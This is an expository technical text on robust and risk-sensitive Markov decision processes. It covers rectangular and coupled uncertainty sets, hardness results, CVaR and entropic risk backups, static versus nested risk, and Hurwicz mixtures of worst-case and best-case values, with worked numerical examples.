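### A policy that learns which model is true

Grand-Clément demonstrates this with two models and two actions. In one model, the first action always leads from the starting state to a good state and the second to a bad one. In the other, the destinations are swapped. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state 0, and both lead back to the start. The agent doesn't know which model is true, but the true model never changes.

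With $\gamma = 0.9$, a deterministic stationary policy guarantees nothing, because one of the models sends it to the bad state every time. The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin at each visit to the start, which earns $\tfrac12\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about 2.37, under either model. An agent with memory can toss the coin once and watch where the action leads. If it leads to the good state, the agent repeats that action forever, and otherwise it switches forever. Under either model this earns

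$$\gamma\Big(\frac12 + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\Big) \approx 4.29.$$

An agent told the true model at the start would earn 4.74. A policy that always begins with the first action and then adapts guarantees 3.84 without the coin, so most of the improvement comes from learning.

The uncertainty set in this example is s-rectangular because only the transitions from the starting state are uncertain, yet the robust backup gives 2.37. The backup keeps a single value for the starting state and minimizes over both models at every visit, even though only one model is still possible after the first visit. If an adversary could choose the model again at each visit, 2.37 would be the most any policy could guarantee.

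Changing the decision rule inside the backup would not fix this. The backup minimizes a quantity that is linear in the transition probabilities, so the minimum over the two models equals the minimum over all their averages, and the backup must return the same number for both sets. For the larger set, 2.37 is correct because the set includes a model in which each action reaches the good state half the time and the agent has nothing to learn. Storing the first observation in the state doesn't help by itself either, because the same unknown would then affect the transitions from several states and the set would no longer be s-rectangular.

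This problem never arises with an sa-rectangular set, so the set does not need to be convex. If the destinations of the two actions could vary independently, the set would include a model in which both lead to the bad state, and learning could not guarantee any reward.

### Starting states and hard evaluation problems

When several states depend on the same unknown parameter, the best action in one state can depend on where else the agent might have started. Grand-Clément gives a one-step example with an unknown $p$ between 0 and 1. In state A, the best action is worth $1-p$. In state B, the agent chooses between 0 for certain and a gamble worth $2p-1$. If the agent knows it will start in B, it should take the 0, because the gamble could be worth −1.

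Now suppose a fair coin decides between A and B. Always taking the 0 in B guarantees only 0, because $p$ might be 1. Gambling in B half the time gives $\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac14(2p-1) = \tfrac14$ for every $p$, because the gamble's value rises with $p$ as A's falls. No policy, even one with memory, is optimal for both starting distributions. An agent that planned to gamble would also want to take the 0 instead once it found itself in B. Hurwicz mixtures can also produce this kind of conflict between a plan and a later choice.

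Without rectangularity, even evaluating one fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that starts from the *Hamiltonian cycle problem*, which is to decide whether a directed graph has a closed route that visits every vertex exactly once. Each vertex becomes a state with a single action, so there is only one policy. The uncertainty set contains every transition table that uses only the graph's edges and in which the probabilities into each state sum to one, as do the probabilities out of it. The agent starts at a marked vertex and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is there.

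An adversary minimizing the agent's return will keep it away from the marked vertex for as long as possible. Because each state's incoming probabilities sum to one, the process spends equal time in all the states that it keeps visiting, so the average time between visits to the marked vertex is at most $n$, the number of vertices. For a given average, irregularly timed visits have a higher discounted value than regular ones. The agent's return is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, with equality only if the visits are always exactly $n$ steps apart, which requires a Hamiltonian cycle. With ten vertices and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is about 1.535, so deciding whether the worst-case return is that low also decides whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

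The condition on incoming probabilities makes the problem hard because it links all the states. If we drop this condition, the uncertainty set becomes rectangular, and ordinary backups find the adversary's best choice in each state.

Finding a good policy can be hard even when evaluating one is easy. If the uncertainty set is a short list of models, a planner can evaluate a stationary policy by trying each model in turn. Yet Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, prove that finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy for a finite list can be NP-hard. They also refute earlier claims, including one of Kitamura's own, that a form of gradient descent on the policy's probabilities finds the best policy for any closed uncertainty set. Their counterexample has three states and two deterministic models. Always taking the second action has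 a worst-case cost of 0.505, compared with 0.1 for always taking the first, but every small change to the worse policy raises its cost, so descent with small steps never leaves it. Whether descent can get stuck this way with s-rectangular sets is still an open question, although value iteration solves those problems without descent.

### How far rectangularity is necessary

These failures do not settle whether some other condition could replace rectangularity. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) examines which uncertainty sets let a planner evaluate policies by solving a fixed-point equation. If the method has to work for every choice of rewards, including rewards that depend on the next state, essentially only s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets qualify.

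A robust backup solves a separate minimization problem in each state. The solutions correspond to a single model only if some model in the set solves all of these problems at once. With a discount factor of zero, one can choose the rewards to produce any combination of linear minimization problems. If, for every choice of rewards, some model in the set solves all the resulting problems at once, the set must let the transition probabilities vary independently across states.

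"Essentially" is needed because the minimum of a linear function over a set depends only on the set's extreme points. Grand-Clément takes the four models in which two unknown probabilities are each 0 or 1, then adds a fifth in which both are 1/2. The enlarged set isn't rectangular, but the fifth model is never the only minimizer, so adding it doesn't change the backup. The exact condition is that the set becomes rectangular once we add all weighted averages of its models.

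Grand-Clément's notes also contain a parallel result about policies. If there are at least two states and two actions, and the uncertainty set is closed and convex, then a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution exists for all rewards and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. Neither result rules out that, for one fixed reward function, backups may happen to give the right answer on a non-rectangular set.

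### Errors with a common cause

The independence that makes backups exact is often implausible. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's example of a patient health model, genetics or demographics may influence the transitions out of many health states, so if the estimate for one state is wrong, the others are probably wrong in a related way. A rectangular set allows every error to be at its worst at once, which lowers the value from 10 to 6 in the coin example.

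The lower value is still a valid guarantee, because the smallest rectangular set around a linked set contains every model in the linked set. But it can be so low that the agent rejects a good policy. Researchers have therefore tried to link errors across states without making the calculation intractable.

**Factor-based sets.** Goyal and Grand-Clement write each next-state distribution as a weighted average of $m$ basic distributions, called factors:

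$$P_{sa} = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i(s,a)\,w_i.$$

The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are fixed and known, while each factor $w_i$ can vary within its own set $\mathcal W_i$, independently of the other factors. Later papers call such sets *r-rectangular*. When the reward doesn't depend on the next state, the robust backup becomes

$$V(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{i=1}^m u_i(s,a)\min_{w\in\mathcal W_i} w\cdot V\Big].$$

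Each round needs only $m$ inner minimizations, compared with one for every state and action in an sa-rectangular problem. At least one optimal policy is stationary and deterministic. However, the planner must first estimate the factors and weights, for instance by factorizing the nominal transition table, and then treat the weights as exact.

The backup is exact because every state's minimization uses the same function $V$, so a factor that is worst for one state is worst for all. The coin bets violate the condition on rewards because heads pays on one toss and tails on the other, so no value of $p$ is worst for both.

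The same fact removes much of the benefit. If each state could have its own version of the factors, the adversary would still choose the same worst factors everywhere. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that a factor-based set gives every stationary policy the same worst-case value as the smallest rectangular set containing it. In two numerical examples, Goyal and Grand-Clement found that policies computed with factor-based sets had better worst-case and nominal returns than policies computed with s-rectangular sets. Given the equivalence, that advantage must come from the size and shape of the sets they compared, not from linking the errors.

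Another approach, the budgeted set, limits how many times the environment can depart from the nominal model, on the assumption that repeated departures are unlikely. If the nominal $p$ in the coin example is 0.6, the two tosses are worth 6 and 4, for a total of 10. With one departure allowed, the worst total is 8, because the adversary can lower the value of only one toss, by 2. With two departures allowed, the worst total is 6 again.

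If the agent can tell when a departure has occurred, the planner can add the remaining budget $b$ to the state and compute

$$V_b(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\min\Big\{\hat p_{sa}\cdot V_b,\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}} p\cdot V_{b-1}\Big\}\Big],$$

where $\hat p_{sa}$ is the nominal distribution and only the nominal term applies when $b = 0$. A budget of $B$ then requires $B+1$ copies of the value table. This is manageable in a finite-horizon problem where each state can occur only once. If the agent can return to a state and the true model is fixed, the planner also has to keep track of which states have departed from the nominal model and how, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Mannor and colleagues (2016) generalized the approach to *k-rectangular* sets, in which the uncertainty that remains after any partial observation can take at most $k$ forms. The optimal policies generally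 need memory, which the enlarged state supplies.

**$L_p$-coupled sets.** In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) put a single limit on the error in the whole transition table. With $p = 2$, the set is a Euclidean ball around the nominal table $\hat P$. They argue that rectangular sets are far too conservative because the ball's share of the cube around it shrinks rapidly as the dimension grows, from about 79% in two dimensions to 0.25% in ten. Most of the remaining volume is near the cube's corners, where many errors are extreme at once.

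Comparing volumes overstates the effect on values, though. Suppose each of $n$ small errors could lower the return by $c$ on its own. The cube allows a total loss of $nc$, and the ball allows about $\sqrt n\,c$. The gap is serious, since the rectangular loss is ten times as large with 100 errors, but it grows as $\sqrt n$ rather than exponentially.

To evaluate a policy, Kumar and colleagues split the ball into infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the error budget among state-action pairs. Each of these is easy to solve by itself, and its worst model shifts probability in the same direction everywhere, by amounts that depend on the division. The remaining problem is to find the worst division $b$ and direction $k$ together:

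$$J_{\text{worst}} = J - \gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{(k\cdot v)\,(d\cdot b)}{1+\gamma\,(k\cdot v_b)}.$$

Here $J$ is the policy's nominal return, $v$ its nominal value function, and $d$ its expected discounted visits to each state. The vector $b$ is averaged over the policy's actions, and $v_b$ is the value function the policy would have if $b$ were the reward. The numerator is large when the shift moves probability from high-value to low-value states and the budget goes to states the policy visits often. The denominator accounts for how changing the transitions changes which states the agent visits, and prevents the adversary from choosing $b$ and $k$ separately.

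Kumar and colleagues report that their algorithms greatly outperform brute-force search. They also point out that the standard hardness proof uses sets with many linear constraints and so doesn't apply to a single ball, which leaves open whether policies can be evaluated efficiently in that case. To get from evaluating policies to finding a good one, they rely on a published guarantee that policy gradient methods converge to the best policy for any type of uncertainty set. Kitamura and colleagues have since shown that no such general guarantee holds. They prove that convergence is still guaranteed if each policy has a unique worst-case model, but anyone using a coupled ball would have to check that condition.

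## Risk-sensitive backups

A risk-sensitive backup keeps the nominal model but replaces the average over next states with a *risk measure*, a function that turns a random payoff into a single score and gives bad outcomes more weight than an average does. Its mathematics is nearly the same as that of a worst-case backup, although it addresses chance in the outcomes and the worst-case backup addresses uncertainty about the model.

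### Three risk measures and their backups

Consider a payoff $X$ that is 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. Its mean is 6. Its *entropic risk* with coefficient $\theta > 0$ is

$$\psi_\theta(X) = -\frac1\theta\log \mathbb E\big[e^{-\theta X}\big].$$

Low payoffs make the exponential large, so they dominate the average. With $\theta = 0.2$, the entropic risk is $-5\log(0.6e^{-2}+0.4)$, or about 3.66. For small $\theta$, it is close to the mean minus $\theta/2$ times the variance, which is 3.6 here. As $\theta$ grows, the entropic risk approaches the lowest possible payoff.

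*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\beta$ is the average of the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes. In the example, the worst half consists of all the failures, which have probability 0.4, and enough successes to make up the remaining 0.1. Its average is $0.1 \times 10/0.5 = 2$. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the payoff at the edge of the worst fraction, which is 10 for the worst half. It does not depend on how bad the outcomes below that edge are.

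The *expectile* at level $\tau$ is the number $m$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb E\big[\tau\,(X-m)_+^2 + (1-\tau)\,(m-X)_+^2\big],$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with 0. At $\tau = 1/2$ it is the mean, and at lower levels payoffs below $m$ count for more than payoffs above it. For $\tau = 0.25$, setting the derivative to zero gives $0.25\times0.6\,(10-m) = 0.75\times0.4\,m$, so $m$ is about 3.33. Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*, build a backup on expectiles. Its practical attraction is that an agent can estimate an expectile from samples by ordinary regression with a lopsided squared error.

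With $s'$ drawn from the nominal distribution $\hat P(s,a)$, the three backups are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{entropic:}\quad & V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\Big[r(s,a) - \tfrac1\theta\log\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-\theta\gamma V(s')}\Big],\\
\text{CVaR:}\quad & V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(V(s'))\big],\\
\text{expectile:}\quad & V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, m_\tau(V(s'))\big].
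\end{aligned}$$

The discount factor stays inside the exponential because entropic risk isn't proportional to the size of the rewards. Doubling the payoff from 10 to 20 raises its score only from 3.66 to 4.45. The right $\theta$ therefore depends on the units of reward.

All three backups converge. Grand-Clément points out that for this, a risk measure $\psi$ needs only to be monotone and *translation-invariant*, meaning that adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the score. The contraction argument for the ordinary backup then still applies.

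### Risk as a worst case over reweighted probabilities

A risk measure is *coherent* if it is also concave and if multiplying all payoffs by a nonnegative number multiplies its score by that number. CVaR is coherent, and so are expectiles with $\tau \le 1/2$. Every coherent risk measure is the lowest mean payoff over some set of probability distributions.

To see why, suppose there are finitely many outcomes, so that a random payoff is a list of numbers. Because $\psi$ is concave, some function $c + q\cdot Y$ is at least $\psi(Y)$ for every payoff $Y$ and equals it at $X$. At $Y = tX$, scaling gives $t(c + q\cdot X) \le c + t\,q\cdot X$, so $tc \le c$ for every $t \ge 0$, which forces $c = 0$. The constant payoffs 1 and −1 have scores 1 and −1, so the weights in $q$ must sum to one. Monotonicity implies that a nonnegative payoff has a nonnegative score, so no weight can be negative. Hence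 $q$ is a probability distribution, and

$$\psi(X) = \min_{q\in\mathcal Q}\; q\cdot X,$$

where $\mathcal Q$ contains the distributions whose mean is never below $\psi$.

For CVaR, $\mathcal Q$ contains every distribution that multiplies each nominal probability by at most $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of failure can rise from 0.4 to 0.8. That leaves 0.2 for success and a mean of 2, as before. For an expectile, the largest and smallest multipliers can differ by a factor of at most $(1-\tau)/\tau$. With $\tau = 0.25$ the factor is 3, so the odds of success fall from 3:2 to 1:2 and the mean is again 3.33. At $\tau = 1/2$ all the multipliers must be equal, so $\mathcal Q$ contains only the nominal distribution. (Clavier and colleagues call it the null set, which is a slip.)

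Entropic risk isn't coherent because it fails the scaling condition, but it has a similar form with a penalty in place of a fixed set:

$$\psi_\theta(X) = \min_q\Big[q\cdot X + \frac1\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat p)\Big].$$

The adversary can choose any distribution over the outcomes that the nominal model $\hat p$ allows, but incurs a penalty for moving away from $\hat p$. Its best choice is proportional to $\hat p\,e^{-\theta X}$, as with the Kullback-Leibler ball. In the example, this lowers the probability of success to 0.169. The mean is then 1.69 and the penalty 1.97, for a total of 3.66. Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on the divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat p)\le -\log\beta$, gives *entropic value at risk* (EVaR). A robust backup with a Kullback-Leibler ball is therefore an EVaR backup, and a radius of 0.08 corresponds to a level $\beta$ of about 0.92.

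With any coherent measure, the risk-sensitive backup is a robust backup on an sa-rectangular set, but a risk-averse agent need not doubt its model. An agent that knows $p$ is exactly 0.6 may score the gamble at 2 because it dislikes bad outcomes, and a risk-neutral agent that thinks $p$ could be as low as 0.2 gets the same score. More data could raise the second agent's score by ruling out low values of $p$, but would give the first agent no reason to change its risk level.

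The level $\beta$ is also not a statistical confidence level. In the example, the CVaR of 2 is a lower bound on the true mean only if the true $p$ is at least 0.2, and choosing $\beta = 0.5$ does not ensure that. Like the Kullback-Leibler ball, reweighting cannot assign probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal model.

### Static and nested risk

Suppose the agent receives 10 only after two independent successes, each with probability 0.6. The chance of this is 0.36, so the worst half of outcomes is all zeros and the static CVaR is 0. Nested evaluation starts with the last step, where the remaining gamble after one success has a CVaR of 2. The first step is then a 60% chance of reaching a state worth 2, which has a CVaR of $0.2\times2 = 0.4$.

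Nested CVaR can give a higher value than static CVaR, which was impossible when static and nested evaluation used the same set of models. As Grand-Clément shows, static CVaR limits the product of the one-step multipliers along each whole path to $1/\beta$, while nested CVaR limits each multiplier separately. Under static CVaR, the adversary can multiply the probability of a first success by 1/3 and that of a subsequent failure by 2.5, because their product, 0.83, is below the limit of 2. Nested CVaR does not allow the multiplier of 2.5.

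Nested CVaR can also be too low. If each toss pays 10 on its own, the static CVaR of the total over the worst half is 6.8, but the nested value is 4. The nested value is lower because nesting can multiply the probability of two bad tosses in a row by 4, twice what static CVaR allows.

Nested scores can also depend on when the agent learns the outcome. If a single draw with a 0.36 chance of success replaced the two tosses, the payoff would have the same distribution, but its nested CVaR would be 0 instead of 0.4. A *law-invariant* measure depends only on the distribution of the total return. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, entropic risk is the only nested measure that is law-invariant, counting the mean and the lowest possible payoff as its limiting cases. With $\theta = 0.2$, it gives 1.86 for both the two tosses and the single draw.

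Static risk has the opposite drawback, which is that the agent may abandon its own plan. Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2019), in *Risk averse stochastic programming*, call an optimal policy *time consistent* if the rest of it remains optimal at every later stage. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets 10 outright or has to choose between a sure 3 and the original gamble. At the start, planning to gamble gives 10 with probability 0.8, so its CVaR over the worst half of outcomes is 6, while planning to take the 3 has a CVaR of 3. But if the agent reaches the choice and applies the same measure again, the gamble's CVaR is 2, so it takes the 3.

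Whether this counts as inconsistent depends on how the agent evaluates its options later, which Pichler and colleagues explicitly include in the definition. For instance, an agent that judged the later choice by its mean would keep to the plan. Nested CVaR avoids the conflict by always taking the 3, but it gives up the plan that looked better at the start.

### Which static objectives dynamic programming can optimize

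Howard and Matheson showed in 1972 how to apply dynamic programming to exponential utility. Maximizing static entropic risk means minimizing $\mathbb E[e^{-\theta Z}]$, where $Z$ is the total return. The exponential of a sum is a product, so past rewards multiply the objective for every remaining option by the same positive number. They cannot change which option is best, so the planner doesn't need to keep a record of them.

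Discounting complicates this because later rewards count for less. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, which has the same effect on risk aversion as replacing $\theta$ with $\theta\gamma^t$. The exact backup is

$$V_t(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\psi_{\theta\gamma^{t+1}}\big(V_{t+1}(s')\big)\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the coefficient falls to about a tenth of its starting value after 22 steps, so the best action in a state can depend on the time step. The entropic backup given earlier keeps $\theta$ fixed and converges to a stationary policy, but that policy is optimal for a nested objective that differs from the static one.

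Ruszczyński (2010) derived dynamic programming equations for nested risk measures in general, over finite and discounted infinite horizons. These equations are exact because the nested objective applies the same measure at each step as the backup. They do not establish whether some larger recursion can optimize static CVaR, which many applications require.

**The risk-level recursion.** Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone proposed such a recursion in 2015. It adds the current risk level to the state and relies on an identity for the return $Z$ of a fixed policy:

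$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \min_\xi \sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\beta\xi(s')}(Z\mid s').$$

The multipliers $\xi$ lie between 0 and $1/\beta$, and the reweighted probabilities sum to one. In the two-toss example, after a first success, the adversary can use a multiplier of 1/3, which lowers the level from 1/2 to 1/6. The worst sixth of the remaining outcomes contains only failures, so the identity gives the correct static value of 0.

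To optimize, Chow and coauthors chose the best action for each combination of state and risk level inside the minimization. Many later papers adopted this method, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can return the wrong value no matter how finely the planner divides the risk levels.

In their counterexample, a fair coin picks one of two starting states. In one, the agent receives 10. In the other, it can take 0 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. At risk level 0.5, taking 0 gives a CVaR of 0, while gambling gives $(0.2\times(-50)+0.3\times10)/0.5 = -14$. The true optimum is 0, but the recursion returns 4.

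The error comes from the order in which the agent and the adversary choose. Let $w$ be the probability that the adversary assigns to the state with the gamble, which in this example is also the risk level in that state. If the agent commits to taking 0, its value is $10(1-w)$, and the adversary sets $w = 1$. The recursion instead lets the agent respond to $w$. Above $w = 0.6$ the gamble has a positive CVaR and the agent would switch to it, so the adversary stops at 0.6, where the value is 4. A real agent cannot respond to $w$, because the reweighting exists only in the calculation. Chow and coauthors had assumed that exchanging the maximum over actions with the minimum over weights made no difference.

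Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to policy evaluation. They prove that when a policy's actions depend on the risk level, the recursion gives an upper bound on the policy's true static CVaR. The bound is exact only if some worst-case reweighting of whole paths can be split into per-step risk levels at which the policy takes the actions on those paths.

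Their condition explains the 4 in the counterexample. The policy that produces it takes 0 at levels up to 0.6 and gambles above that. The agent reaches the state at level 0.6 and takes 0, so its true CVaR is 0. But the reweighting that gives this true value puts all the probability on that state, which corresponds to a level of 1, where the policy would gamble. The recursion therefore never pairs that reweighting with the action the agent takes. This conflict can't occur with a policy that ignores the risk level, so the recursion evaluates such a policy correctly.

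Godbout and Durand also show that a single policy cannot serve every initial risk level, which had been one of the method's main attractions. In a small problem with three actions, they find that starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 each require a different action in the same state. The running risk level in that state is 0.5 in all three cases, so no deterministic policy based on state and risk level can be optimal for all of them. A better algorithm would not help, and they recommend training a separate policy for each target level.

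**Recursions that work.** An older method remains valid, as Hau and colleagues stress. CVaR can also be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \max_z\Big[z - \frac1\beta\,\mathbb E\big[(z-Z)_+\big]\Big].$$

For a fixed threshold $z$, the best policy minimizes the expected shortfall below $z$. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that this becomes an ordinary Markov decision problem once the state includes the reward accumulated so far. The planner then searches over $z$. It maximizes over both the threshold and the policy, so the order doesn't matter. In the counterexample, every threshold between 0 and 10 gives the correct value of 0. The disadvantage is that the extra state variable is continuous and has no natural bounds, whereas a risk level always lies between 0 and 1.

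Static VaR can use the risk level safely. Hau and colleagues write it as a maximum over ways of dividing the level among the next states, so again both choices are maximizations. EVaR fails more badly than CVaR, because the recursion that Ni and Lai proposed in 2022 can be wrong even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues correct it by making each state's share of the divergence budget count towards the total, but the corrected version still fails when the planner optimizes over policies. A planner can instead use the formula

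$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\beta(Z) = \sup_{\theta>0}\Big[\psi_\theta(Z) + \frac1\theta\log\beta\Big],$$

solving an entropic problem for each $\theta$ and searching for the best one.

| Static objective | Risk-level recursion, fixed policy | Risk-level recursion, optimization | Exact alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk | not needed | not needed | backup with coefficient $\theta\gamma^t$ |
| CVaR | exact if the policy ignores the level | can fail | add accumulated reward to the state |
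| EVaR | exact after correction | can fail | search over entropic problems |
| VaR | exact | exact | not needed |

### Risk over a posterior on models

The measures so far penalize randomness within a known model. An agent can also apply them to its uncertainty about which model is true. It computes a policy's expected return under each model, uses its belief over models to form a distribution of these expected returns, and applies the risk measure to that distribution. For example, if the agent's belief about $p$ is uniform between 0.4 and 0.8, the gamble's expected payoff is uniform between 4 and 8, and its CVaR over the worst half of models is 5. If the agent learned that $p$ was exactly 0.6, the CVaR over models would rise to 6, while the CVaR over outcomes would remain 2.

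Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, motivate this separation with Ellsberg's experiment, in which most people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than on one with an unknown mixture. They start from a prior distribution over models and apply either entropic risk or CVaR. By the dual forms above, each criterion amounts to letting an adversary choose a different prior, subject to a penalty or a limit. They prove that some optimal policy is also the Bayesian optimum for the adversary's prior. The problem reduces to the original Bayesian one as risk aversion falls to zero, and approaches the robust one as risk aversion grows without limit.

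The agent still learns, because the adversary chooses the prior once and the agent then makes ordinary Bayesian updates. In the earlier example, where two models swap the destinations of two actions, the robust limit of the Bayesian problem therefore has a value of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the robust backup. To achieve this higher value, the planner must include beliefs in the state and find the worst prior.

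Bäuerle and Rieder illustrate the method with a statistician who must decide whether a success probability is 1/3 or 2/3. Each observation costs 1 and a wrong decision costs 10. A risk-neutral statistician should make one observation if the probability she assigns to 1/3 is between 13/30 and 17/30, and otherwise decide immediately. A statistician who assigns 1/3 a probability of 0.1 and applies entropic risk with $\theta = 0.1$ should act as if that probability were 0.232, or 0.2 if she instead uses CVaR over the worst half of models. In both cases she still decides immediately, but with less confidence in the more likely answer.

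Their further claim that a deterministic policy is always enough fails in this example. At $\theta = 0.3$ the worst prior is 13/30, where deciding immediately and observing once are equally good. Under the entropic criterion, where lower scores are better, deciding immediately scores 3.56 and observing once scores 4.33. Deciding immediately with probability 0.64 and otherwise observing once scores 3.09. Any optimal policy must be Bayes-optimal for the worst prior, and these are the only two deterministic policies that are. The mixture beats both, so the statistician has to randomize. A policy that is optimal for the worst prior can still perform poorly under another prior, and mixing the two policies hedges against this.

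## Hurwicz backups that mix worst-case and best-case values

A worst-case backup ignores everything an action might gain. Pittarelli's example of how timid maximin can be suggests giving good cases some weight too. The *Hurwicz backup* does this at every step:

$$(H_\alpha V)(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\Big(\alpha\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)} p\cdot V + (1-\alpha)\max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)} p\cdot V\Big)\Big].$$

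The Hurwicz backup is the robust backup at $\alpha = 1$ and the *optimistic backup*, which scores each action under its most favourable model, at $\alpha = 0$. The uncertainty sets here are rectangular by state and action. Each score needs two inner optimizations instead of one, but maximizing $p\cdot V$ is the same as minimizing $p\cdot(-V)$, so the fast worst-case methods also find the best case.

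### Convergence and the position of the fixed point

Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes*, study models with lower and upper limits on each transition probability. They prove that the worst-case and best-case backups are monotone and contract at rate $\gamma$. The Hurwicz backup inherits these properties because its weights are nonnegative and sum to one. Raising the next states' values cannot lower the inner minimum or maximum, so it cannot lower their weighted average. If two value functions differ by at most $d$, their inner minima and maxima also differ by at most $d$, and so do the weighted averages. As with the ordinary backup, discounting then makes the Hurwicz backup a contraction, so value iteration converges to a unique fixed point $V_\alpha$.

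The Hurwicz fixed point $V_\alpha$ lies between the robust fixed point $\hat V$ and the optimistic fixed point. The robust backup leaves $\hat V$ unchanged, and the Hurwicz backup of any function is never below its robust backup, so applying the Hurwicz backup to $\hat V$ gives at least $\hat V$. By monotonicity, further Hurwicz backups never lower the values, and they converge to $V_\alpha$, so $V_\alpha \ge \hat V$. A symmetric argument gives the upper bound. Comparing two weights in the same way shows that $V_\alpha$ never increases as $\alpha$ increases.

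### The value as the return under one model

Now fix a policy $\pi$ and suppose that each set is convex. Let $V$ be the policy's Hurwicz value, and let $p^-_{sa}$ and $p^+_{sa}$ be the distributions that minimize and maximize the average of $V$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Their mixture $p^\alpha_{sa} = \alpha p^-_{sa} + (1-\alpha)p^+_{sa}$ is in the set because the set is convex. An average is linear in the probabilities, so

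$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, p^\alpha_{sa}\cdot V\big].$$

This is the ordinary equation for the value of $\pi$ under the model that uses $p^\alpha_{sa}$ for every state and action, and rectangularity ensures that this model is in the uncertainty set. The Hurwicz value of a policy is therefore its expected return under one possible model. When the agent also optimizes, $V_\alpha$ is the ordinary optimal value of a model built in the same way, so a Hurwicz planner acts like an ordinary planner with an adjusted estimate of the model. The adjustment depends on which next states are valuable, so the planner can't make it before solving the problem.

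The fixed point is therefore a lower bound on the true return only if $\alpha = 1$ or the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the policy's value. For example, Risky has a Hurwicz value of 5.4 at $\alpha = 1/2$, which is what it earns at $p = 0.6$, but it earns only 3.6 if the true $p$ is 0.4. A planner who wants a lower bound can get one by evaluating the finished policy with the worst-case backup.

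If the model set is not convex, the Hurwicz value may not equal the return under any model in the set. For example, if the set contains only $p = 0.4$ and $p = 0.8$, Risky still has a Hurwicz value of 5.4, but neither model gives it that return.

**Symmetric sets.** Suppose the set is symmetric about the nominal distribution, so that if it contains $\hat p + u$, it also contains $\hat p - u$. Let $w$ be the largest value of $u\cdot V$ over these deviations, which is half the width of the range of next values. The worst next value is $\hat p\cdot V - w$, the best is $\hat p\cdot V + w$, and the mixture is

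$$\hat p\cdot V + (1-2\alpha)\,w.$$

At $\alpha = 1/2$, the Hurwicz backup equals the ordinary backup, however large the set is. A higher $\alpha$ subtracts a multiple of the width from the ordinary backup, and a lower $\alpha$ adds such a multiple to it.

In the three-state example, the next values in the $L_1$ ball with budget 0.4 range from 4.5 to 8.5, so a weight of $\alpha = 0.75$ on the worst case gives 5.5. The pure worst case with a budget of 0.2 is also 5.5. More generally, for $\alpha \ge 1/2$ the Hurwicz backup on a symmetric set equals the worst-case backup on the same set shrunk towards the nominal model by a factor of $2\alpha - 1$. Its fixed point is therefore a lower bound on the value for models in the smaller set. An observer could not tell from the agent's choices whether it mixes the worst and best cases over a large set or uses only the worst case over a smaller one.

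The range is no longer symmetric around the nominal value once a probability reaches zero. With a budget of 0.6, the range in the example is 3.5 to 9, because only 0.2 of probability can be moved out of the state worth 0. The halfway value is 6.25, slightly below the nominal 6.5.

**Contamination sets.** These sets are usually asymmetric. If an arbitrary distribution gets weight $R$, the mixture has the closed form

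$$(1-R)\,\hat p\cdot V + R\big[\alpha\min_x V(x) + (1-\alpha)\max_x V(x)\big].$$

With $R = 0.2$, this is $7.2 - 2\alpha$ in the example, so $\alpha = 1/2$ gives 6.2 and $\alpha = 0.35$ recovers the nominal 6.5. When $R$ is the same everywhere and the arbitrary distribution can reach any state, the bracketed term shifts all values equally, as the worst-case term did, so $\alpha$ does not affect the policy.

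### Mixing over the agent's own actions

A similar-looking formula does something else. In 2003 Chris Gaskett proposed β-pessimistic Q-learning, which replaces the usual Q-learning target with

$$r + \gamma\big[(1-\beta)\max_{a'}Q(s',a') + \beta\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

The minimum in Gaskett's rule is over the agent's own next actions, and the rule has no uncertainty set. Suppose the next state offers actions worth 5 and 5.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracketed term is 5.36. If the state also offers an action worth −100, which the agent would never choose, the term drops to −5.14. That action would not affect a Hurwicz backup over models. But Gaskett's rule makes no correction when every action in the next state has the same value, even if that value rests on one doubtful estimate.

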